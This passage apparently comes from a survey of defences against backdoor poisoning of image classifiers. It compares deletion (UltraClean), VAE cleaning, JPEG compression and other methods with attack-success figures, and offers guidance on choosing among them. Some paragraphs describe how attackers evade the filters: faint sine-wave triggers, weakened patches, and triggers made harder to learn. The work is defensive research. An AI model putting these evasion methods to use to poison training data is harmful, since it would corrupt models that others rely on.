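Against the same patch attack that both filters had failed to stop, deleting 30% of the images reduced attack success to 0.83%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.27% to 83.91%. Deletion also reduced the success rates of three other dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10 from at least 97% to between 0.15% and 3.06%. The filters weaken the patch enough to change the predictions of a classifier that already has the backdoor, but not enough to stop a new classifier from learning it.

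Deleting poisoned images works only if nearly all of them are removed. The table shows a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 in which Zhao and Lao poisoned 4% of the images (2,000). The attack puts a patch on pictures of the target class that are already hard to classify.

| Images deleted | Poisoned images left | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2,000 | 99.98 | 87.73 |
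| 5,000 | 224 | 74.95 | 87.29 |
| 10,000 | 107 | 52.94 | 86.66 |
| 15,000 | 52 | 1.59 | 85.00 |

The attack still succeeded more than half the time with only 107 poisoned images left among 40,000. UltraClean reduced that number to 52, but also deleted about 13,000 clean images. Choosing what share of images to delete is difficult without knowing how many are poisoned. Zhao and Lao suggest searching for a share that keeps accuracy above some minimum, but that procedure doesn't check whether the backdoor is gone.

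Smooth triggers also evade the filters. In one test, 148 traffic signs carried a faint sine wave. Deleting 10% of the dataset removed 9.45% of the poisoned images, and deleting 30% removed 39.86%, which is little better than deleting at random. This is probably because a sine wave contains no sharp detail, so both filters leave it in place. Attack success still fell from 51.53% to 1.91%, perhaps because UltraClean deleted the most influential poisoned images. Accuracy also fell, from 95.49% to 88.54%. A VAE would tend to preserve such a wave for the same reason it preserves a blended photograph.

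Large datasets can be easier to clean this way. When 400 of the more than one million pictures in ImageNet were poisoned, deleting 3% of the data removed 78% of the poisoned pictures. Attack success fell from 48.00% to 0.20%, and accuracy barely changed. But the attacker can make detection harder by weakening the perturbation. When Zhao and Lao tested weaker versions of the patch attack in the table, the attacks still succeeded between 21.56% and 47.59% of the time after deletion.

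In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue that advanced methods for removing poisoned samples assume a network learns the link from trigger to target label more easily than it learns natural features. They dispute this assumption, and an attacker could exploit it by making the trigger harder to learn. VAE cleaning makes no assumption about how quickly a classifier learns the trigger, so it might still work against such an attack, provided the trigger takes many bits to encode.

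### When to choose a VAE

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, say that existing defences against unlearnable examples fail against adaptive attacks, rest on unrealistic assumptions or work only on some kinds of poison. A defender therefore has to decide which of these weaknesses matters least for their dataset.

A VAE is a reasonable choice when the labels are probably correct, the defender has no clean images, and the likely poison is faint noise on a large share of the pictures. D-VAE has the best results of the methods compared under these conditions, and it takes less than an hour on one graphics card for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. It is also a better choice than deletion when every image is poisoned, because deletion would leave nothing to train on.

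JPEG compression is the sensible defense to try first against faint backdoor noise on about 1% of the images. It stopped Narcissus as well as the generative cleaners did, and it needs no training. A learned cleaner is worthwhile if a classifier trained on the compressed images loses more accuracy than the defender can accept. PureGen suits a defender who can train an energy or diffusion model on public images and run the extra steps.

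If the trigger is a patch and the poisoned images have wrong labels, deleting or relabelling those images should come before cleaning pixels. Deletion with UltraClean is simpler when data are plentiful. When data are scarce, correcting the labels keeps more of the dataset, as Zhou and colleagues do with DataElixir and as VIBE does during training. Running a VAE afterwards could weaken triggers on images the detector missed, but some image detail would be lost.

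Mendata is the better fit for a defender with correct labels and a small but varied set of trusted pictures, especially if the trigger may be common.
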